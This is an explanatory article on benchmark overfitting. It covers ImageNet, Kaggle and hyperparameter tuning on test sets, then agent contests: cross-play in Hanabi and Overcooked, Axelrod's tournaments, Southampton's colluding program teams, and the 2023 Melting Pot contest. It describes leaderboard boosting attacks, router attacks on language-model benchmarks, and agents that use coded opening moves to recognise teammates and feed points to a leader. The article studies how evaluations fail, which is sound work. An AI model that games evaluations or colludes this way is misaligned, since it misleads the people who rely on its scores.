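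$$\frac{w}{w+c}\times\text{(ImageNet-like pictures)}\;+\;\frac{c}{w+c}\times\text{(unfiltered candidates)}$$

Here $c$ describes how selection frequencies vary in the candidate pool. With ten workers and $c=4$, the paper's illustrative value, 29% of the new test would still resemble the unfiltered pool.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one, so the new pictures were less clear. Reweighting the new test by these measurements alone reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that accounts for this noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

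The correction also changed the slope from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Gains on the old test now carry over about one for one, so the argument that they grow on new photographs no longer holds. The gains still don't shrink noticeably, which is the more important finding. The remaining 3.6 points could come from distribution shift, overfitting or further noise in the workers' judgements, which Engstrom and colleagues could not separate.

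Organisers of a cooperation contest could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they want new scenarios as hard as the old ones, so they run a standard agent for a few episodes in many candidate scenarios and keep those where it scores about the same as it did in the old ones. Some of the matches will be due to luck, and the new set will be harder or easier than it appears. They can check for this by running the standard agent again in the chosen scenarios and discarding the first results.

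### Explanations for the mild results

In theory, far more overfitting is possible. On a two-answer test as large as the one in the voting contest, a boosting attack using all 35,247 submissions would add about 8 points to the score. But a single team with 100 submissions could add less than half a point, even deliberately. The size of Kaggle's tests may explain much of its good record. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have smaller tests that were used for years, so researchers have looked for other explanations.

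In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out that most models make the same mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on a photograph if both were right or both were wrong. On average, two models agreed on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made unrelated mistakes.

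Testing many similar models is less likely to produce a misleading score than testing the same number of unrelated ones. When the choice of test photographs happens to raise one model's score, it usually raises a similar model's score too, but the union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score as if these errors never coincided. If two equally good models agree on 85% of 50,000 photographs, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of at most 0.17 points, compared with about 0.27 if their mistakes were unrelated.

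The ordinary union bound shows that ImageNet is large enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Mania and colleagues show that this number is about four times larger if the models agree with each other 85% of the time. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that some photographs are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest. This assumption isn't quite true, but all 66 models in the study did classify the same 28% of photographs correctly.

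The similarity persists when a search uses earlier scores to guide later choices. Mania and colleagues ran an automatic search of this kind for better network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty random designs from the search agreed on 97.5% of photographs, enough to raise the number of testable models about tenfold.

Similarity between models protects a test only as long as people submit similar models. The router attacks on language-model benchmarks worked by mixing two existing models that tended to make different mistakes. In a cooperation contest, successive versions of one team's agent may be as similar as two ImageNet models. Agents that clean first are less similar to agents that eat first, because each type does well with co-players that defeat the other.

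Another explanation is the number of possible labels, since Feldman and colleagues proved that more labels make a test harder to attack. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined exactly how much overfitting is possible. But even with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a good model's top two guesses often include the right one, so an attacker can reduce the problem to nearly a yes/no question by considering only those two.

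The number of labels doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the 40 Kaggle contests scored by AUC had only yes/no labels and show the same overall pattern as the rest. A cooperation contest would get little protection from its agents' many possible actions anyway, since a choice as simple as whether to clean or eat first may decide a scenario.

A third explanation is that researchers in effect follow the Ladder by responding only to clear improvements, although Allouah and Duchi showed that this protects less when there are many ways to be best. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour one explanation over another, and Mania and colleagues expect that several work together. The third explanation can at least be checked directly, because some entrants have published what they did after each score.

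### Two entrants with small public tests

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) documents a contest in which entrants measured muscles in 309 ultrasound images. The public leaderboard used 103 of the images and the final test used the other 206. Many images were consecutive frames from the same recording, and by Kooklan's grouping the 309 images came from about 197 separate recordings.

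Kooklan compared the public and final test scores of 65 pairs of entries, each pair differing in a single decision. Large effects carried over from the public test to the final one. For example, some scanners store images slightly stretched, and ignoring this raised the error score by 0.029 on the public test and 0.037 on the final one. Kooklan also made 20 small corrections late in the contest, but only nine had an effect in the same direction on both tests, when about ten would be expected by chance.

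Most of the corrections changed the public score by less than the chance variation in these comparisons, which was 0.005 to 0.008. Kooklan was therefore responding to noise, which the Ladder would have hidden. This is one entrant in one contest, but it shows that a careful person doesn't always wait for a clear improvement. The damage was limited because the corrections were tiny, and the entry still came 69th out of 690.

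The other record is in Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*. The contest tested small add-ons to a language model on about 500 hidden reasoning problems, and the public leaderboard used a few hundred of them. Other entrants discussed a default setting for one type of puzzle that raised the public score and lowered the final one. Patel also lists both scores for several submissions:

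| Submission | Public score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Another entrant's model, used for reference | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| Patel's main version | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Patel's best on the final test | 0.844 | 0.860 |

The order is reversed, so anyone who chose by public score would have picked the worst of the three. Patel says that the reference model overfitted the public problems. That may be true, but the 2.4-point difference between the model's public and final scores is too small to establish it. If the 500 problems were divided evenly, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points from luck alone.

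Some small tests have been used far more heavily. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, or 100 scores per task, compared with eight per item in Kaggle's speech contest. They acknowledged a risk of overfitting, but the number of submissions doesn't measure how much occurred.

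### Tuning on the test on purpose

Contest records don't show what would have happened without the feedback, but researchers can find out by tuning the same model with and without access to the test. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did this for hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate.

They used five benchmarks and eight kinds of model on each. In every run they divided the data at random, trained a model with 30 random combinations of settings, and picked a winner twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test itself. The difference between the two winners' test scores is the inflation. With 30 runs per model, this took 36,000 trained models:

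| Benchmark | Items before splitting | Average inflation, by model | Models that overtake another if only they tune on the test | Models that overtake another if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
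| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 2,767 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Tuning on the test inflated the scores of all 40 models, but for 35 of them the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The best model on each benchmark stayed the best when every model was tuned this way, but 18 of the 40 overtook another model when each was the only one tuned. A contest's ranking is therefore more reliable if all teams make about the same number of submissions.

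The inflation was lowest on the largest dataset and highest on the smallest. It is a selection effect rather than adaptive overfitting, because the 30 combinations did not depend on one another's scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that build on earlier results could produce larger gaps.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) asked how often further tuning makes the chosen model worse, which is closer to what a contestant would ask. They call this overtuning and measure it as the loss in true performance divided by the largest true gain reached during tuning. Suppose a model starts at a true accuracy of 0.60, reaches 0.70 during tuning and ends at 0.69 because a later version got a luckier validation score. It has lost 0.01 of a 0.10 gain, so overtuning is 0.1. If the model ends at 0.58, overtuning is 1.2 and the team would have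 done better not to tune.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the tuning records of seven earlier studies, leaving out runs in which tuning had hardly helped. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 10% lost everything they had gained from tuning. The studies differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and more than 15% lost all their gains.

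In the study examined most closely, increasing the data from 500 points to 5,000 nearly halved the odds of overtuning. Trying more settings raised the odds at first, then made little further difference. In the same study, two programs that choose each new setting based on earlier scores had 9% and 21% higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when they did overtune, they lost about a quarter less.

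These results suggest that a small test is a greater danger than feedback itself. With 500 data points and a single split, the tuning program evaluated each setting on 100 items. That is closer to the size of an agent contest than the tests in ImageNet or the large Kaggle contests are. At that size, noise can lead even an ordinary search to the wrong setting.

### Which of these conditions agent contests share

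Agent contests have one advantage over Kaggle and ImageNet, which is that teams get few scores. A Melting Pot team could see at most about twenty hidden-scenario scores, and under the theory, twenty scores can do less damage than hundreds. Some agent contests report one fixed score per entry, as most Kaggle contests do, while others, such as Neural MMO, publish several.

No agent contest has anywhere near 10,000 independent test items. A contest with 12 hidden scenarios, or even 50, has fewer than the smallest of Kaggle's outliers, which had 90 items. Organisers also usually write scenarios for a purpose instead of drawing them at random from a large pool. If they write new ones for the final test, a drop in score may reflect a change in difficulty, as it largely did on the rebuilt ImageNet. Comparing early and late entries helps less than it did with ImageNet, because photographs that are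 harder for one classifier are usually harder for all of them, whereas a new co-player may raise one agent's score and sharply lower another's.

Models in the Kaggle and ImageNet tests also have no opponents or partners. The correct label of a photograph stays the same whatever a model answers. In the river game, a reciprocator starts cleaning if enough focal agents clean and stops if they don't, so an agent's behaviour changes the test as it runs. An agent can therefore gain points by learning the habits of particular co-players, in training or through the leaderboard. The Kaggle and ImageNet results don't show whether such gains survive when the co-players change.

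## Experiments and tournaments on fitting to particular co-players

An agent's gains with particular co-players often disappear when the co-players change. In one card-game experiment, agents lost almost 90% of their score when they played with partners from other training runs. That loss came from training rather than contest feedback, since nobody resubmitted anything. Tournaments between entrants resemble resubmission more closely, because people study the results of one tournament and write new programs for the next, but the opponents also change between tournaments.

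### How an agent comes to suit its partners

Agents that learn together can settle on a convention, such as always passing on the left, that fails with a partner who passes on the right. They can also learn private signals, or how far they can push a co-player before it retaliates. In the river game, an agent that trains with reciprocators that clean only if two others do will let the river fill up if it later meets reciprocators that require three.

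An agent can pick up such habits in training, when a learning algorithm adjusts it over many games with known partners, or later, when its team changes it in response to contest scores. If the agent suits only its training partners, it does badly with hidden co-players and gets a low score, as it should. But an agent that has been fitted to the hidden co-players using earlier scores gets a high score. Training can also inflate a score if the hidden co-players happen to resemble the training partners, but that advantage, like one from a leak, is present from the first submission.

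### Partners from another training run

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely agents fit their training partners. They trained a pair of agents several times from scratch, changing only the seed, which is the number that sets a program's random choices. Then they let player 1 from each run play 100 episodes with player 2 from every run. If $\bar D$ is the average score of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average score of pairs that did not, the proportional loss is

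$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

Lanctot and colleagues call this effect *joint-policy correlation*. The table gives results for several small grid-world games. The last column is for agents that trained against a changing mixture of co-players instead of a single partner:

| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss | Loss after training with a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
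| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Reaching a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

The loss was largest on the map where agents could see the smallest share of their surroundings. It almost vanished in the last two games, presumably because players can do well in them without coordinating. A contest that includes such games may therefore be a poor test of how well agents play with unfamiliar partners.

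In laser tag, players score by hitting each other, and the table adds up both players' points. A lower total means fewer hits, not necessarily worse cooperation. The experiment shows how much the agents' play depended on a familiar partner, and that variety in training reduces this dependence. On the smallest map, training with a mixture lowered the total by about two points when agents played with their own partners and raised it by more than six when they played with strangers.

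### Levers and Hanabi

In *self-play*, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself, and its self-play score is its score with those copies. *Cross-play* tests agents with partners they did not train with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the difference with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine levers is worth 1 point, and a match on the tenth is worth 0.9.

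A pair trained by self-play agrees on one of the nine levers and scores 1. But the nine are interchangeable, so another pair may settle on a different one. Two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is a better choice with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one that both agents can single out by the same reasoning.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a partner whose view of the game has its interchangeable parts randomly relabelled. If $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, $\phi$ is a random relabelling and $J$ is the average score, the method maximises

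$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

A habit of choosing the third lever is useless under this objective, because the third lever is a different one for the partner.

They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. For each method in the table, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents, using four network designs and three seeds:

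| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Judged by self-play scores alone, the four methods look equally good. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card".

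Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play bot and 9.15 with an earlier self-play bot, which had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Cross-play between seeds was therefore a poor test of how the bot would do with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem by examining how robust such methods are to implementation details.

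In three-player Hanabi, agents trained by the basic version of a later method, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play between training runs, a much smaller gap than Other-Play's 23.98 and 17.36. But they scored only 13.10 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. Contest organisers who draw all their background agents from one training method could miss this kind of weakness.

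### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. They used five kitchens, each with its own coordination problem, and recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each.

They split the recordings in two and trained a separate model on each half to imitate human play. They used one model as a training partner and held out the other for testing, much like the background agents in Melting Pot. Agents trained by self-play did very well with themselves and far worse with the held-out model. Agents trained with the first model did much better with the held-out one than the self-play agents did.

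Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and assigned each one type of agent for all five kitchens. The agents trained with models that imitated humans scored significantly higher overall. They led in three kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two.

The self-play agents' habits explain some of the difference. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they played as if everyone would walk round the counter in the same direction, and kept colliding with people who didn't. The people sometimes learned to step aside, and a rigid agent can score well because its partners adapt in this way. That probably explains why the gap was smaller with real people than with the imitation.

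Having more training partners doesn't help much if they are all alike. Agents trained in a population had much the same trouble with people as self-play agents, and Hu and colleagues also found that population training failed in Hanabi. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), however, reports that agents trained with varied partners and varied kitchens coordinated better with people than agents trained with earlier methods. Each of its 73 participants played with six types of agent in random order.

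All these agents learned a single kind of game from scratch. Language-model agents are trained on a great deal of text about human conventions, so they may be less likely to develop private ones, but these experiments don't test that. The cross-play final of the 2024 Concordia contest, which paired language-model agents from different entrants, is more direct evidence on this question.

### Axelrod's second tournament

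In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play this game repeatedly against every other entry. Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won the first tournament against 13 other entries.

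Axelrod published a detailed analysis of his first tournament and held a second. The 62 new entrants could design their programs around the lessons of the first (Axelrod, 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). This is a form of resubmission with one round of very detailed feedback.

One lesson was that forgiveness improves a strategy's score. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anybody had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th.

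Other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of them, Tester, defects on the first move. If the other player retaliates, Tester goes back to cooperating; otherwise, it soon starts defecting on every other move. Tit for Two Tats never sees two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points a move while Tester averages 4. Tit for Tat retaliates at once, after which both players average about 3 points a move. But Tester came only 46th, because many other entries punished it.

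Tit for Tat won again, and publicity from the first tournament may have helped. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that many entrants designed their programs to resemble Tit for Tat or to cooperate with programs like it, which made the field of opponents more favourable to the previous winner.

Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code from Axelrod's tournament and reran it 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament once, so Tit for Tat's published win was partly luck. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, Borufsen's program did best of the originals but came 16th out of 272.

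Automatic training produced seven of the top eight strategies in this larger field. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how such strategies trained against more than 170 known opponents and then won tournaments against the same collection. Many of those opponents were also in the field of 272, so the high rankings are weak evidence of how the strategies would do against opponents they hadn't trained against. The other strategy in the top eight, Omega Tit for Tat, was written by hand. It ranked 12th among the later strategies alone and third when the 1980 programs were added.

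### Southampton's team in 2004

A tournament for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work added noise that sometimes reversed a program's intended move, and it invited researchers to enter more than one program. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe how their group at the University of Southampton took advantage of multiple entries in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*.

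Each of their programs began a game with a prearranged sequence of moves. If the opponent's opening matched the team's code, the program treated it as a teammate. Ordinary members then cooperated with the team's leader while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a move and the member nothing. Members defected against any program they didn't recognise, which kept rivals' scores down. The winning leader played plain Tit for Tat against outsiders.

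The University of Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma competition, and one leader finished 13% ahead of the best rival. *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university's announcement, openly called this collusion. Slany and Kienreich, who wrote Omega Tit for Tat, also entered a group of cooperating programs.

In simulations with 18 rival programs, Rogers and colleagues measured how much teammates help:

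| Southampton programs | Leader's points per move | Best rival | Ordinary Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and 1 member | 2.344 | 2.347 | 2.207 |
| Leader and 2 members | 2.427 | 2.298 | 2.168 |
| Leader and 4 members | 2.568 | 2.218 | 2.103 |

The leader was the best program in the tournament by the usual measure, but it was not especially good at cooperating with programs outside its team. It played them much as ordinary Tit for Tat does, so nearly all of its advantage came from its teammates.

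The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005. By then many more researchers had copied the idea. In the tournament without noise, members of different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton won the noisy tournament again, this time by 5%, using an error-correcting code to make its 15-move signal more reliable.

The team did not need leaderboard feedback to succeed, because its members were programmed with the code from the start. Its success does show that programs can recognise particular co-players from their opening moves, even through noise. An attack on hidden scenarios would require the same ability, but would be harder because hidden background agents send no agreed signal. However, a Melting Pot team could build recognition signals into its own focal agents, since several of them often play in the same scenario.

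### Live ladders

Some contests run continuously on a live ladder, where entrants' agents keep playing each other and teams can replace an agent at any time. Kaggle's simulation competitions are broadly of this type. In Battlesnake, a programming game in which entrants' snakes compete on a grid, every snake starts with the same estimate of its skill and the same uncertainty. Each game updates both numbers, and the uncertainty shrinks as the snake plays more.

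The rating measures success against the current entrants. Suppose agent $i$ averages $a_{ij}$ points against co-players of type $j$, which make up a share $p_j$ of its opponents. Its overall average is

$$S_i=\sum_j p_j\,a_{ij}$$

When a team changes its agent, the values of $a_{ij}$ change. The agent's average can also rise or fall without any change to the agent, because the shares $p_j$ change when other teams change theirs.

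Scores from Axelrod's first tournament show how large this effect can be. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint every program's score against every other. The table follows three entries against two opponents: a program by James Graaskamp, and RANDOM, which chooses every move by chance. The scores against a single opponent are real, and the mixtures are averages of them:

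| Ten opponents | Tit for Tat | Nydegger | Tideman and Chieruzzi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 RANDOM | 441 | 464 | 573 |
| 9 RANDOM, 1 Graaskamp | 457 | 461 | 547 |
| 5 RANDOM, 5 Graaskamp | 519 | 449 | 442 |
| 10 Graaskamp | 597 | 433 | 310 |

The ranking reverses completely between the second row and the third. Against RANDOM, the best policy is to always defect, which averages 600 points over 200 moves. Tit for Tat should average 450 because it cooperates on half its moves. Against Graaskamp's program, Tit for Tat maintains mutual cooperation almost throughout, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry doesn't. Tit for Tat overtakes that entry once Graaskamp's program makes up about 32% of the opponents.

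On a live ladder, the mix of opponents may change partly because of the rankings. If a team learns to exploit a popular opponent, that opponent's owner can see its rating fall and replace it. The team then no longer benefits from having fitted to that opponent, even if the organisers do nothing. This correction doesn't happen during a contest that uses a fixed set of held-out co-players.

But a live ladder has no fixed standard of comparison either, so a team can't tell from a rising rating whether its agent has improved or its opponents now suit it better. Organisers could find out by testing each new version against a frozen set of old opponents, though a team that saw those scores could fit its agent to that set too. If the ladder lets a team keep several agents active, new submissions also add co-players to the test, and some of them could feed points to the others, as Southampton's did.

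The scoring rule also affects which strategies rank highly. Many ladders rate players by wins, but Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the first tournament by wins instead of points, Tit for Tat fell from first place to last, and the two rankings were practically unrelated (correlation −0.10). Counting wins could therefore lead entrants to stop cooperating, even on a ladder that carefully prevents overfitting.

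### How far this evidence reaches

The laboratory experiments show that an agent can score high with familiar partners yet fail almost completely with strangers. They are not direct evidence about resubmission, because the agents learned from vast numbers of games with partners they could play at will, whereas a contest team sees only a few average scores.

Tit for Two Tats is the closest case. It would have won Axelrod's first tournament but placed 24th in the second. However, Maynard Smith had Axelrod's full analysis to work from, not just a score, and the second field included programs designed to exploit forgiveness. The drop therefore reflects a change in the opponents and cannot be used to estimate how far an entry would fall against new opponents of the same kind.

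Organisers could measure overfitting from resubmission with a controlled contest. They would write a large pool of co-players and divide it at random into a hidden test and a final test. Half the teams, chosen at random, would see their hidden-test scores after each submission, and the other half would see no scores until the end. If resubmission causes overfitting, scores should drop more from the hidden test to the final test for the teams that saw their scores than for the teams that didn't.

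## The 2023 Melting Pot contest

In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, teams saw how their agents scored in hidden scenarios, adjusted the agents and resubmitted them. The organisers then reused those scenarios in the final test. In their report on the contest, Trivedi and colleagues describe several of the best entries as overfitted. Most of the behaviour that led them to this conclusion has other explanations, mainly that the metric ignored the background agents' rewards. Resubmission may also have raised some scores, but nobody has published the comparison that would show by how much.

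### The four games

More than 600 people took part. Each team submitted agents for four games, one of which was Cleanup, the river game with seven players.

Allelopathic Harvest has 16 players and 348 berry plants in three colours. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other, and normally half the players prefer red and half prefer green. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour. Agapiou and colleagues define the chance that an unripe berry ripens in a given step as $5\times10^{-6}$ times the number of plants of that colour. A field of unripe berries split evenly among the colours therefore yields about 0.2 ripe berries per step, while a field of one colour yields about 0.6. All players gain if they settle on one colour, but they disagree about which, and each would rather eat berries than replant them.

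The third game is a prisoner's dilemma played on a map. Eight players walk around collecting items that stand for cooperation or defection, and when two of them interact, the items they carry determine their moves. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration* (Qin, Deng and Deng, 2024), a paper by one of the teams, lists the same payoffs for this game as Axelrod used in his tournaments.

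In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn random rewards from walls they have claimed by touching them or firing a claiming beam. They also have a zapping beam that can destroy walls and remove other players for the rest of the game. A removed player's walls become free for others to claim.

### Three phases of scoring

The amount of feedback and the number of scenarios changed as the contest went on:

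| | Development | Practice | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 22 public | 12 hidden | 51 hidden |
| Episodes per scenario | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| What teams could submit | Two entries a day | Two entries a day for ten days | Up to three of their earlier entries |
| Teams | 73 | 23 | 23 |
| Teams above the best baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

During development, teams had the code for the 22 public scenarios, including the background agents, so they could run them on their own computers as often as they liked. Nine were river scenarios, six used the prisoner's dilemma, four used Territory and three used Harvest. For the final, each team's best-scoring entry counted. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* banned extra accounts and kept the final leaderboard secret until the NeurIPS conference.

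The organisers put all scores on a common scale. If $r$ is the focal agents' average reward in a scenario, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the rewards of the worst and best baseline agents there, the scenario score is

$$\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

They averaged these scores within each game and then across the four games. A score above 1 means that an entry beat the best baseline, which in most scenarios was an *exploiter*, an agent trained directly on that scenario. Beating the exploiter is not always difficult, because in some scenarios, including the public river scenario with visiting free riders, it did no better than an agent acting at random. Where all the baselines are weak, even a moderately competent agent can score far above 1. If the baselines range from 10 to 20 points, for example, an agent with 60 points scores 5.

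Shortly before the practice phase, the organisers also corrected an error in this calculation and announced the correction in AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*. They expected the rankings to stay the same, but early development scores are not directly comparable with practice scores.

In each phase, eight teams beat the best baseline, which is mildly reassuring. If agents tuned on the public scenarios had failed badly in the hidden ones, fewer teams would probably have stayed above the baseline. But Trivedi and colleagues do not say whether these were the same eight teams, and a team whose score fell from 1.4 to 1.1 would still count as beating the baseline. Neither their report nor its appendix compares each team's practice score with its final score.

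### Practice scenarios in the final test

According to Trivedi and colleagues, the organisers drew the 12 practice scenarios at random from a set of 51, three from each game, and then used all 51 in the final. Teams had therefore already seen scores on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios. AIcrowd, however, told entrants that the practice scenarios had the "same distribution" as the final ones, which suggests two separate sets.

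Suppose a team's adjustments raised its average in the 12 practice scenarios by $d$ but did nothing for it in the other 39. If all scenarios count equally, its final score rises by

$$\frac{12}{51}\,d\approx 0.24\,d$$

A false gain of 0.08 in practice would thus add about 0.02 to the final score. The share changes a little if the games had unequal numbers of hidden scenarios, because each game counted for a quarter of the total. For example, if the 51 were split roughly in proportion to the public scenarios, with 21 for the river, 14 for the dilemma, 9 for Territory and 7 for Harvest, the final score would rise by $0.28d$. An even division gives almost the smallest possible share, so 0.24 is a low estimate.

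The overlap also makes overfitting harder to detect. In this example, the team's score falls by only $0.76d$ from practice to final, although its agents lose the whole of $d$ in scenarios they had not been adjusted to. Anyone with both scores can correct for this. If $P$ is an entry's average in the practice scenarios and $F$ its average in the final, its average in the other 39 scenarios is

$$U=\frac{51F-12P}{39}$$

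An entry with $P=1.10$ and $F=1.00$ would have $U=0.97$, so the drop to compare with chance is 0.13 instead of 0.10.

### What twelve scenarios can measure

A dozen scenarios can guarantee little about the accuracy of the scores. If $k$ entries are fixed in advance and scenario scores lie between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence all $k$ scores are within $\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2n)}$ of their true values, where $n$ is the number of scenarios. Two submissions a day for ten days make $k=20$, which gives a margin of error of 0.53 for 12 scenarios and 0.26 for 51.

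These figures assume that the scenarios are independent random draws and that episodes add no noise. The first assumption is close enough for the practice phase, because the organisers drew its 12 scenarios at random from a fixed set of 51. The 0.53 figure therefore limits how far a fixed entry's practice score could be from its average in the final. The 0.26 figure is harder to interpret because the organisers constructed the 51 scenarios themselves.

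Contest scores could also go above 1 or below 0, which widens both margins in proportion to the range. The margins don't cover entries that teams adjusted based on earlier scores.

The number of submissions has little effect on the margins. AIcrowd later moved the submission deadline to 18 November. If teams saw practice scores from the scheduled start on 1 November until then, they could have had 36 scores instead of 20, which would widen the margins only slightly, to 0.55 and 0.27.

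The likely error is much smaller than the worst case. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* contains figures from which we can estimate it. As a simple benchmark for other predictions, the organisers predicted an entry's score in each scenario from its average in other scenarios. For the winning team's best entry, the mean squared error was 0.048, on a scale where the lowest score in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. This corresponds to a standard deviation between scenarios of about 0.22. A random 12 of the 51 scenarios would then give an average that differs from the overall average by about

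$$0.22\times\sqrt{\frac{1-12/51}{12}}\approx 0.055$$

This figure is rough because the organisers tested their predictions on only about five scenarios at a time. It also applies to a single fixed entry, so it leaves out any selection effect from choosing the best of 20 versions.

Twenty episodes per scenario, however, gave teams quite precise feedback on the 12 scenarios. With the episode noise assumed in the earlier example, the difference between two versions' practice scores varies by only about 0.027 because of chance differences between episodes.

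### The hand-written winner

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using trained agents. In the river game, the agents first walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others in the line only pick apples. The first cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has recently seen at least two other players in the water. The second follows the same rules, except that it must have seen at least three other players. Each returns to cleaning when it has seen no apples for three steps.

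These rules let the agents adapt to different co-players without knowing which scenario they are in. Among altruists, the cleaners see others in the water and leave to eat, while among free riders they keep cleaning.

Trivedi and colleagues credit the team's success largely to iterative refinement. The developers watched their agents in various scenarios, found weaknesses and changed the agents' rules. This could have caused adaptive overfitting, depending on which scenarios they used. They could have done nearly all of this work in the public scenarios, where they could watch every game, while the practice phase gave them only average scores. The report does not separate the two sources of feedback.

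Another team, monkey_king, also wrote its rules by hand. Its agents meet by the river during the first 30 steps, line up and count their teammates. They then divide the work:

- With two agents, one eats and the other cleans or eats depending on how much dirt and fruit it sees.
- With three, one cleans and two eat.
- With four or more, one cleans, one switches between the jobs as needed, and the rest eat.

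This is a sensible way for a team to deal with not knowing how many of its agents will play together. It also gives the agents a clue about the hidden scenario, since scenarios differ in the number of focal agents. A team could have used its practice scores to tune the rule separately for each group size, and a boosting attack needs that kind of control. Nothing in this team's description suggests that it did.

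### Recognising teammates

Several teams built in signals so their agents could distinguish each other from background agents. In Territory, Marlshmallows' agents begin with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from the claiming beam. If a neighbour doesn't perform the same sequence, they treat it as a background agent. Agents can see only about half the other players at the start, so they also fire the claiming beam whenever they meet a new player. A player that fires it more than eight times must be a background agent, because there are only eight other players.

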